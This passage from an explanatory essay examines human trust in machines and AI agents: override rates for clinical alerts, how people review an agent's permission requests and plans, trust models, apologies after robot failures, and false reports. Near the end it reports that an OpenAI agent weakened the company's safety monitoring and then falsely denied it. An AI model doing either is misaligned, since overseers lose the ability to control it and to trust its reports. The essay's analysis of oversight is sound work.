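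However, the override rate hardly varied with whether the patient had received the drug before or how severe the recorded reaction was. It was 98.9 per cent for patients who had received the drug before, 98.8 per cent for patients with no record of it, and 98.5 per cent when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Prescribers who weighed each alert would surely have treated these cases more differently. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they expect the false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common recorded reason, given in 42.8 per cent of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which is poor evidence that prescribers took precautions.

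*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) notes that researchers usually infer alert fatigue from overrides and response times, assuming that tired clinicians dismiss alerts without considering them. However, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns that an override may equally reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision.

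*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a much rarer kind of alert, which warns about common anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genetic tests show that they break these drugs down slowly. There were 2,361 such alerts between 2020 and 2024, about nine a week. Prescribers overrode 37 per cent of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 34 and 40 per cent with no clear trend. They overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, but only about 4 per cent of the others. These prescribers evidently took account of the patient's history, whereas the Alabama figures suggest that prescribers there did not. High override rates are not inevitable, but the two groups of prescribers differed in too many ways to show whether the alerts' rarity or their basis in the patient's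 own test explains the difference in override rates.

### Asking permission for every action

An AI agent that asks permission before it acts produces a similar stream of interruptions, but it usually asks about every action of a given type, such as running a command, whether or not the particular action looks dangerous. In the formula above, *h* and *f* are then both 1, so the share of requests that deserve a refusal equals the base rate.

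Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97 per cent of single permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval. Anthropic published the article in August to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check. It was testing its own product, and its case for the change is stronger if human review looks poor, but these are still the largest-scale figures available on how people review an agent's actions.

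Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

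The testers had little to lose, because the code and the computer were not theirs, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. That would make them look more careless than they are at work, though knowing that they were being evaluated would have the opposite effect. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through 50 requests before meeting theirs may have been quick approvers from the start. Still, a refusal rate of 5 per cent is close to the 3 per cent at which ordinary users refuse ordinary requests. If the testers refused harmless requests about that often, those who met the dangerous command late hardly distinguished it from harmless ones.

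People do better in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1 per cent of those the task required.

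Yan's participants had only 18 requests to judge. Each described the action in plain language, including the recipient or amount, and more than a third should have been refused. They were also judging something different, since an unrequested action is not necessarily dangerous. Their answers varied with the likely harm. For example, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

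Seeing fewer requests did not make people stricter in this experiment. A second group had a model approve routine actions and saw only ten requests, including all seven unrequested actions. It blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing for each kind of action whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask or must never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, against 40.3 per cent in the group that had to review every action. Recruitment for the third group continued after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison. All three groups felt about equally in control, so people's sense of control did not reflect how much they had stopped.

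### Why a plan draws more scrutiny than a command

Users may approve single requests more often than plans because, as Anthropic concedes, most single requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 per cent of them, so approving 97 per cent would not suggest carelessness. A user may also reject a plan that contains no mistake, because she wants a different approach or has changed her mind on seeing the details. The two rates alone cannot show that people read plans more carefully, and the best evidence that they neglect single commands comes from the planted command.

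There is still good reason to expect users to check plans more carefully. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms of the user's goal, so she can compare it with what she wants without special knowledge. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about what made them step in while an agent worked. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command. A plan exposes the problems that most often made developers step in, while they are still easy to correct.

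Users often can't tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and people's files, and found that 31 involved approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reading the request carefully reveals almost nothing unless the user also opens the script, so a real check takes more effort while clicking "yes" stays just as easy.

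Another 80 of the 290 reports involved people who had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Sessions without these checks produce no approvals to count, so the 97 per cent figure covers only requests made while the checks were on.

Wu and colleagues did link one habit to closer review. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without a close look, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The researchers think a list of changes gives people something concrete to check. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and careful developers may simply be more likely to both inspect code changes and review risky actions.

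### Approving without looking

Some developers seem to distrust an agent and still approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 62 per cent of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, yet 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent did so. The figure was 70 per cent among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43 per cent among those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

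A person can therefore follow the steps of checking without really assessing what they see, much like the students in the spacecraft experiment who opened all the evidence and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Five hundred approvals in a log might come from someone who trusts the agent, someone who distrusts it but has stopped reading, or someone who read every request and found nothing wrong, so the number of approvals measures neither trust nor safety. The difference between a person's responses to good and bad requests is more informative, as it is with a machine's suggestions. Because bad requests are rare in ordinary work, an organisation may have to plant some to measure that difference.

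## Why misplaced trust tends to persist

People learn how good a machine is mostly by working with it. An operator who distrusts a controller and switches to manual sees little of what the controller would have done. One who trusts it completely never checks it, so she misses any mistake that leaves no obvious trace. Her trust affects how she uses and questions the machine, which determines what she sees of its performance, and that in turn shapes her trust. If this loop brings in little new evidence, a wrong opinion can last indefinitely. The quiz teams that muted an AI teammate too early had this problem, because the AI could no longer buzz and they could not see whether its buzzing deserved more confidence.

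### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust as a number between 0 and 1:

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Here *α* stands for the good evidence a person has about the machine and *β* for the bad. Each success adds a fixed amount to *α*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *β*. The two amounts can differ, and they vary from person to person. The starting values express the opinion she brings with her. (Strictly, trust in the model follows a beta distribution, a spread of likely values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.)

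Suppose an operator starts at *α* = *β* = 2, each success adds 1 to *α*, each failure adds 1 to *β*, and the machine gets 18 of its first 20 jobs right. If she learns how every job turned out, *α* rises to 20 and *β* to 4, so her trust rises to 20/24, or 0.83. If she never uses the machine and hears nothing about it, her trust stays at 0.50. If she works by hand and her colleagues mention the machine only when it fails, *β* rises to 4 while *α* stays at 2, and her trust falls to 0.33.

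The table adds a worse machine, which gets 12 jobs right, and an operator who accepts every result without checking it and counts it as a success.

| What she learns about the 20 jobs | Trust if 18 were right | Trust if 12 were right |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Failures only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| No failures, and she assumes success | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Only the first row gives her a fair idea of either machine. Her trust in the better one is still below 0.90 because her starting opinion counts for as much as four jobs, but it would reach 0.89 after 200 jobs at the same rate. More time does not help in the other rows. If someone heard only about failures, their trust would fall to 0.08 after 200 jobs, because failures add up even if the failure rate never changes.

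Guo and Yang built the model for people who learn the outcome of every task straight away, so the last three rows go beyond what they tested. Their test used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time helped them find the threats, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. Its predictions were off by about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models.

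Most people's trust settled as evidence accumulated, as the model predicts, but some people's swung up and down throughout. Four participants, whom Guo and Yang call "disbelievers", reported very low trust almost all the time. They had seen the detector's results on trial after trial like everyone else, so a lack of evidence cannot explain their low trust. Some misplaced trust evidently persists because of the person, whatever evidence they receive.

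### Failures cost more than successes earn

In an earlier experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, which simulated a pasteurisation plant, trust rose slowly while a pump worked well and dropped sharply when it failed. But the pump failed on only two of the 50 main trials, so its failures may have stood out because they were rare. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) used an aid that failed more often, giving correct advice 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants answered alone, saw the aid's advice, and then gave a final answer. After learning whether that answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

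| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On average, a failure lowered trust more than two and a half times as much as a success raised it. If a success adds 1.5 points and a failure removes 4, trust tends to fall when the machine is right less than about 73 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the changes probably also depend on how high trust already is.

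Even a fair-minded observer would show much of the gap between how far a failure lowers trust and how far a success raises it. In Guo and Yang's formula with equal weights, a failure moves trust *α*/*β* times as far as a success does. Someone whose trust stands at 0.8 has four times as much good evidence as bad, so one failure moves her trust four times as far as one success, because the failure is more surprising. The ratio in the experiment was lower than that. The weights that Guo and Yang estimated for people in the drone task are better evidence of overreaction than the gap itself, since most of those people gave a failure more weight than a success.

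Extra weight on failures can keep trust too low even when nothing is hidden. If a machine is right in a share *r* of cases, and successes and failures carry weights *w*ₛ and *w*_f, trust in the model eventually settles at

*r*·*w*ₛ / (*r*·*w*ₛ + (1 − *r*)·*w*_f)

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles at *r*, the machine's reliability. With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, which Guo and Yang use as an illustration, trust in a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.78, and further experience would not close the gap. In the memory experiment, trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. All three averages are below the aid's accuracy, which is consistent with extra weight on failures, although a trust rating of 82 does not necessarily mean that a person expects 82 right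 answers in 100.

The table also shows a clearer bias. When people had the right answer and the aid advised the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own. The aid had made the same kind of error in both cases, and Yang and colleagues treat the difference as outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its outcome. An operator who happens to catch a controller's mistakes may therefore judge the controller too favorably.

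The aid's successes, on the other hand, raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). Yang and colleagues count this as a bias too, but it is easier to defend, because an aid that corrects a person's mistake is more useful than one that confirms what they already knew.

### When only users see the evidence

Everyone in the memory experiment saw the aid's advice on every trial, however little they trusted it, but operators who can switch a machine off may not get this evidence of how well it works. Gao and Lee (2006) modelled this situation in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* by turning Lee and See's account of trust into equations. They distinguish automation whose performance is always visible from automation that people can judge only while using it. For example, an air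 traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even when she chooses not to act on it, but people have to use a photocopier's sorter to find out how well it sorts pages.

In the model, an operator holds a belief about how capable the machine is and another about her own skill. Her trust and her self-confidence gradually follow these beliefs, and her preference for the machine is the difference between the two. She switches to the machine when the preference rises above a threshold, and to manual control when it falls below the same threshold with a minus sign. Between the two thresholds, she carries on with whatever she was doing. Leaving out the random fluctuations that Gao and Lee include, and using the rate of change that fitted their data,

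preference = ½ × previous preference + ½ × (belief about the machine − belief about her own skill)

Suppose she rates the machine at 0.9 and herself at 0.6. Her preference is 0.30, which is above the threshold of 0.27 (also from Gao and Lee's fit), so she uses the machine. A fault then cuts the machine's capability to 0.2, and she sees this at once. Her preference falls to −0.05, then −0.23, then −0.31, so she takes over only at the third step, when it is below −0.27. This delay is the inertia in the model. Because of the threshold, she goes from full automation to none in a single step.

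Suppose the fault clears just as she takes over. If she can see the machine's performance while working by hand, her preference climbs back above 0.27 in five steps and she returns to automation. If she can't, her belief about the machine only drifts back towards the opinion she started with. A drift that closed a fiftieth of the remaining gap at each step fitted Gao and Lee's data slightly better. At that rate she would need more than 150 steps to return, even though the machine had worked perfectly since she took over. If she had originally rated it no higher than herself, she would never return. Random fluctuations would bring some operators back sooner.

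Gao and Lee compared the model with records of 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls, and grew over ten trials. People tended to use automation for all or none of a four-minute trial. The model accounted for between 74 and 79 per cent of the variation in their use of automation, depending on the condition. When Gao and Lee set the threshold to zero, the model accounted for 6 per cent in the condition they examined, because the simulated operators kept switching between automatic and manual control.

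These results support the threshold more than the trap. Every trial began in automatic mode, so people regularly saw how the automation was doing, and Gao and Lee treated its performance as always visible. The slow return to automation whose performance is hidden appears only in their simulations. Gao and Lee suggest that this slow return could explain a conflict between earlier experiments. Trust in Lee and Moray's pump never fully recovered after its reliability improved, while people in two other studies promptly went back to automation after failures. Hidden performance is a plausible reason for the difference, but those studies differed in other ways.

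Early luck matters a great deal when people can learn how well a machine works only by using it. In Guo and Yang's formula with equal weights, an operator who starts at *α* = 3 and *β* = 1 has a trust of 0.75. Suppose she uses the machine as long as her trust in it is at least 0.65, which is how much she trusts herself. If the first job succeeds and the second fails, her trust rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.67, so she continues. If the first job fails, her trust drops to 0.60 and she stops, so she never sees the second job succeed. With a machine that is right nine times in ten, one such operator in ten would give up after a single job. A later study of the people still using the machine would find them satisfied, because it would leave out those who came to distrust it after one job.

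### Comparing the machine's record with one's own

An operator can overcome misplaced distrust if someone shows her how the machine performs while she is not relying on it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students and an automated aid judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

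According to a summary in Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, students with no experience of an automated aid tended to overrate it, which led to misuse when the aid performed worse than they did. Experience pushed them towards disuse, even when the aid performed better. Disuse disappeared when the students received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own and did not see its individual decisions.

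The comparison probably mattered because reliance depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence. Suppose the aid is wrong on 10 slides in 100 and a student on 20. If she remembers all the aid's errors but only half of her own, the two look equally accurate to her, and she has no reason to use the aid. A running score gives her the correct count for both. Hiding the aid's decisions may also have helped, since a student who never sees the aid miss an obvious soldier can't lose trust in it for that reason. Explanations differ from feedback, because telling the students why the aid might err raised their reliance even when the aid did not deserve it.

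A score of this kind requires somebody to know the right answers, which in many jobs outside the laboratory emerge late or never. It also describes the machine as a whole, like the single accuracy figure in the income experiment, so it can lead an operator to use a better machine but won't help her notice which of the machine's answers are wrong.

### Errors that nobody sees

Using a machine corrects overtrust only if the operator notices its errors. A burnt batch of milk is obvious, so an operator who trusts a bad heater controller will soon trust it less. A misclassified invoice or a wrong figure in a long report may go unnoticed for months. The operator in the last row of the first table has a machine whose errors go unnoticed, and her trust reaches 0.92 whether it gets 18 jobs right or 12.

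A person who trusts a machine rarely checks it, so she is slow to discover its errors. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases and she checks a share *q* of them, she will find her first error after 1/(*q*·*e*) items on average. For example, if a software update raises the error rate from 2 to 10 per cent while she is checking one item in 20, she will catch her first error about 200 items after the update on average, having missed about 19 others. If her checks catch only half of the errors they cover, she will need about 400 items. Each check that finds no error also gives her a reason to check less, which delays the discovery further.

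The spacecraft experiment fits this account, since students who had met an early error were less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis. All the students could have verified every diagnosis, so those who had not met an early error lacked only a reason to look harder.

An operator's opinion of her own ability can also go uncorrected. In Gao and Lee's juice plant, people could judge their manual skill only while using it. Simulated operators who began with a low opinion of that skill kept preferring automation, because running the plant automatically taught them nothing about how well they could have run it themselves. Similarly, a developer in the AI coding trial who finished a task with AI never saw how long it would have taken without it, which may be one reason the developers misjudged AI's effect.

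Distrust is easier to correct when operators check a machine's suggestions than when they avoid using it. An operator who checks every suggestion from a good machine wastes a lot of time, but after a few dozen checks without finding an error, she has reason to trust it more. An operator who stops using the machine saves that time but learns nothing about how reliable it is. Both might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire.

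### When distrust makes the machine worse

In the examples so far, the machine's performance has not depended on how much people trust it. It may when people and machines share tasks, because a person who loses trust in the machine may stop helping it. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play two rounds of a computer game in which they moved boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. One player could carry a light box, two could move a medium box much faster than one, and a heavy box needed both. For half of the participants, the robot performed badly in the second round, breaking boxes, putting them in the wrong place and fetching them out of order.

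Trust in the failing robot fell from 4.15 to 1.44 on a five-point scale, while trust in the working robot barely changed. When the failing robot called for help with a box, people's average response time rose from 15 seconds in the first round to 30. For people with the working robot, it fell from 12 seconds to 7. The effect on response time was small and only just significant, and response times after the failures varied greatly from person to person.

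There were other signs of withdrawal, but none were statistically significant. People asked the failing robot for help less often (4.9 times, down from 7.0), and they carried fewer boxes with it for each one they carried alone. More of them said they had gone first for boxes they could move by themselves. Hardly anyone broke boxes on purpose to skip the heavy ones, though the game allowed it.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues interpret the slower responses as a loss of the human's own trustworthiness, but they may equally have been good tactics. The two players shared a score and had limited time, so it made little sense to help carry a medium box that the robot was likely to drop. Whatever the motive, a robot that waits 30 seconds for a partner delivers fewer heavy boxes, so the person sees a worse result and has another reason to work alone. Two rounds were too few to show whether trust and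 performance keep lowering each other in this way. If they do, the person's low opinion of the robot would become more accurate over time, and comparing trust with performance would no longer reveal that it had once been too low.

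## What the machine says after it fails

A person who has given up on a machine sees little of its later work but can still receive a message from it. Researchers call such a message trust repair. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as something an autonomous system does to raise a person's trust after an act that lowered it. By this definition, a repair succeeds whenever trust rises, whether or not the machine deserves more trust.

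### What each message could tell an operator

Suppose the controller in the pasteurisation plant has burnt a batch of milk. Its panel could show any of the following messages.

| Message | Example | What it could tell her about later batches |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry about the burnt batch." | The controller registered the failure |
| Explanation | "The temperature sensor read four degrees low." | Which batches are at risk, and what needs fixing |
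| Denial | "The scheduler sent the wrong flow rate." | If true, the controller is as good as before, but the plant still has a fault |
| Promise | "This will not happen again." | Nothing, unless something has changed |
| Warning beforehand | "70 per cent sure the temperature will hold." | How often to expect a failure |

A message is evidence about future performance only if a machine that will soon fail again is less likely to send it than one that won't. A programmer can easily attach "sorry" to every error, so the word reveals little. An explanation can offer more. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), the longest explanation for a wrong delivery blamed a smudge on the robot's cameras and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens. A customer could check the lens, whereas the script that combined an apology and a promise gave her nothing to check.

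An apology carries some information if the machine detected its own mistake, because such a machine can stop or call for help. In *Oops, I Did It Again* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked on a physical task with a robot that failed repeatedly. They rated the robot higher when it showed awareness of its failures, particularly failures of grasping and planning.

The usefulness of a message also depends on the kind of failure. A controller with a weak sensor has a problem of competence, and an accurate explanation tells the operator where the weakness is. A controller that reported a false temperature has a problem of honesty, which researchers usually class under integrity. That failure casts doubt on its other messages, including any apology. People seem to distinguish between the two. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that integrity failures did more harm to moral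 trust, while competence failures harmed trust in the robot's performance. After both kinds of failure, denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation.

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, 2019) tested how 82 participants responded when a robot broke a promise to them in a competitive game. The robot framed the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity, then responded with either an apology or a denial. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot framed the breach as a matter of integrity and responded with a denial.

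### Apologies and warnings from a virtual teammate

Esther Kox and her colleagues in the Netherlands have run the most detailed experiments on apologies. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021), 66 people, mostly students, played a soldier returning to base in a shooting game. A virtual robot, controlled by a hidden experimenter, advised them three times whether to take shelter or move on. The second time, it reported no enemies, but one appeared. The robot then admitted to everyone that its advice had been wrong. Some participants were also told that it was really sorry, some were told why it had erred (the enemy carried an ally's weapon), some were told both and some neither.

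Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale after the robot erred, then rose to 4.44. Trust recovered clearly among participants who heard both regret and a reason, and the recovery was borderline significant (p = 0.056) among those who heard only regret. The reason alone produced no significant recovery, although it was the only part of the message that indicated when the robot might err again.

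The evidence for regret is weaker than it looks, because the group that heard both messages already trusted the robot least before hearing them and so had more room to recover. That group still finished with less trust than the group that heard neither. The apology improved what people reported about the robot, but no message significantly changed their willingness to follow its next piece of advice, which had dropped from 6.09 to 4.43.

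*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) compared 64 civilians with 65 military personnel. Participants watched videos of two house searches, filmed from the searcher's viewpoint, in which a drone scouted ahead. One drone gave only its advice, and the other added how certain it was, such as "70% certainty". On the second floor of each house, the drone gave the all-clear, and the searcher then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. Half of the participants then heard an apology that gave a cause, such as a faulty camera signal, and expressed regret, while the rest heard nothing. Participants rated their trust from one to six before the error, after it, and again after a third piece of advice whose outcome they did not yet know.

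| | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the error | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| Trust after the error | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| Trust at the end | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Average trust with and without certainty figures | 3.62 and 3.36 | 3.54 and 3.35 |
| Did certainty figures soften the fall? | Yes | Not significantly |
| Did the apology speed recovery? | Yes | Not significantly |

Civilians who heard the apology regained 0.80 points, against 0.34 for those who heard nothing. Trust recovered somewhat even without a message, perhaps because nothing else went wrong in the meantime. Military participants regained slightly more trust overall than civilians, so they were not less forgiving. Several told the researchers that people in the forces will say "I was wrong" but rarely "I am sorry". This could plausibly explain why the apology had a significant effect only among civilians, but Kox and colleagues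 analysed the two groups separately, so their results do not establish that the groups responded differently.

The certainty figure acts as a warning before the failure. It made no difference to civilians' trust while the drone was right, but after the error their trust was 0.43 points higher with the figure than without it. An impartial observer would react the same way, because if a 70 per cent figure is accurate, three such all-clears in ten will be wrong, and one error is weak evidence against the drone. But each participant saw only one of these all-clears fail and could not judge whether the figure was accurate, so a designer could shield a bad drone from blame by attaching 70 per cent to everything.

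### Mistakes and deliberate choices

Machines that choose their own actions can also harm a partner on purpose to achieve another goal. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students went on two simulated patrols behind a partner who was supposed to steer them around explosives. Half followed a human soldier and half followed a four-legged robot. On each patrol, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. On one patrol the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because the team was losing time.

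| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Explanation | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Quickest route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Quickest route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Quickest route | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

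The results were the same for the human and the robot. Explaining the choice lowered perceived benevolence further. The explanation failed as a repair, but the person on patrol learned from it that her partner would trade her safety for speed, which she needs to know before she follows that partner again.

People can accept a choice they would have made themselves. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people fight virtual fires with a robot. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was evacuating someone the player could not see. Half of the players read only "I'm busy," and the other half read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Thirty seconds later, the robot was available again to both groups.

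Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 8.11 to 4.26 out of ten without the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end it had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it. The reason was true and gave players information about the robot's priorities, so it was an informative repair. But the result is fragile because each group had only 19 people. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups (6.35 points without the reason and 5.79 with it).

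### Small effects, weaker with repetition

Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared an attempt to repair trust with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect of repair was statistically significant, but Esterwood considers it too small to be of practical use.

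Larger figures often come from comparing the same people before and after an apology. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a construction robot failed at two tasks, and each time it showed a sad face and apologised. Participants regained 44 per cent of the trust they lost in the first failure and 38 per cent of what they lost in the second. Some of that recovery might have happened without an apology, as it did among the civilians who heard none.

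Trust repair works less well after repeated failures. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures no strategy fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that only apologised. This is what we would expect if people treat a promise as a claim they can test. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that in some conditions a denial does worse than no repair.

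There is less evidence on chatbots. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people broadly preferred apologies that explained the error, but they disagreed about which apology was suitable when the chatbot had made something up. The experiment had no condition without an apology, so it could not show whether apologising helped.

### Trust the machine has not earned

A trust repair can work by changing how a person feels about a machine that has not improved. In the clearest example, the partner explained that its sensor was weak. It carried the same sensor for the rest of the patrol, so the explanation gave people reason to expect more missed explosives, yet their ratings of its ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0. Some participants blamed the sensor rather than the partner, but this distinction does little to protect someone walking behind both. Every participant heard one of the two explanations, so there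 was no group without one for comparison, and part of the rise may have come from the quiet minutes that followed.

Supporters of trust repair can argue that people often trust a good machine too little after one visible error, and Kox and colleagues defend repair mainly for such cases. But the same words have the same effect on trust in a bad machine. Suppose a failure leaves a person's trust at 0.70 and an apology raises it to 0.80. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the apology halves the gap between the person's trust and the machine's reliability. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, the apology doubles the gap. To test whether a message informs people, an experimenter would have to give it both to people whose machine had overcome its fault and to people whose machine had not, then see whether they could tell the difference. None of the experiments by Kox and her colleagues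 did this.

### Enough trust instead of more

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a different goal called trust satisficing, which means settling for a level of trust that is good enough. They argue that a team needs only as much trust as its current task demands, and that this amount changes during a mission. When trust falls short, the team can raise it, or it can reduce the amount needed by giving a person more control of the robot. When the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, the team should lower trust, for example with a warning.

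The idea fits the earlier figures on when to check a machine's answer. A person should accept the answer unchecked if its chance of error is below 21 per cent when an error wastes ten minutes, or below 2.9 per cent when it wastes an hour. In the ten-minute case, there is no reason to send a message that lowers her estimate of the error rate from 15 to 5 per cent, because she should accept the answer either way. But trust that is sufficient for one task can still be inaccurate. If she believes the machine errs 1 per cent of the time and it really errs 10 per cent of the time, she is still right to accept its answers when an error wastes ten minutes. When an error wastes an hour, she will keep accepting answers that she should check.

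The proposal therefore needs measures of the robot's reliability as well as of trust and the level of trust the task requires, such as 0.80.

| Her trust | The robot's real reliability | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | Show her its record |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | Leave her trust alone and give her more control |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Nothing |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | Warn her, or give her more control |

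A system that compares only trust with the requirement cannot distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. In Webb and Hunt's outline, a robot would infer falling trust from signs such as fewer delegated tasks, closer monitoring and more manual overrides, and could then try to repair it. An operator who overrides a robot because it is heading for a hole would produce the same signs, and an apology then would work against a correct judgement.

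Lowering the requirement is the most promising part because it makes a task safer without persuading anyone, but it needs an operator with the time and skill to take over. The framework as a whole remains untested, though its support includes an earlier experiment with 22 people, in which changes in trust were associated with how closely a person and their most-used robot moved in sync.

### When the account is false

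If a machine reports nothing after a failure, the operator knows she has only her own observations. A false report can stop her from checking. Suppose a machine does 100 jobs and fails at ten, and the operator believes whatever it reports. As before, a check takes 100 seconds, redoing a job takes 120, and an undetected error wastes an hour.

| What the machine reports | What she does | Total seconds |
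|---|---|---|
| All ten failures | Redoes ten jobs | 1,200 |
| Nothing | Checks all 100 jobs and redoes ten | 11,200 |
| Seven failures, and success on the other 93 jobs | Redoes seven jobs and misses three errors | 11,640 |

Honest reports save her nearly three hours, but three false ones leave her slightly worse off than silence would. With one or two false reports she would still be better off, and if errors did little harm she would not have checked anyway, so a false report is not always worse than silence. False reports are most dangerous when she already suspects something and asks about it directly. Silence would lead her to check for herself, whereas a false denial gives her a reason not to.

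Once she finds that one of the 93 reported successes is false, she cannot tell which of the others are false, so she has to check them all. The machine's explanation of the error does not help much, because the false report came from the machine too.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story in The Pulse of NH. The company said it had no satisfying explanation for why its agents weakened the monitoring.

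A user who receives such a denial cannot tell from its wording whether the agent lost track of its own actions or is misleading her. She needs a record of what happened that is made independently of the agent and that the agent cannot edit or switch off. She can then compare a random sample of the agent's reports with the record. If the agent misreports one job in 20, a sample of 59 reports will show no mismatch only about 5 per cent of the time. Detecting rarer false reports takes a larger sample, and every denial is worth checking when the possible harm is serious.

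## Designing communication and trust together

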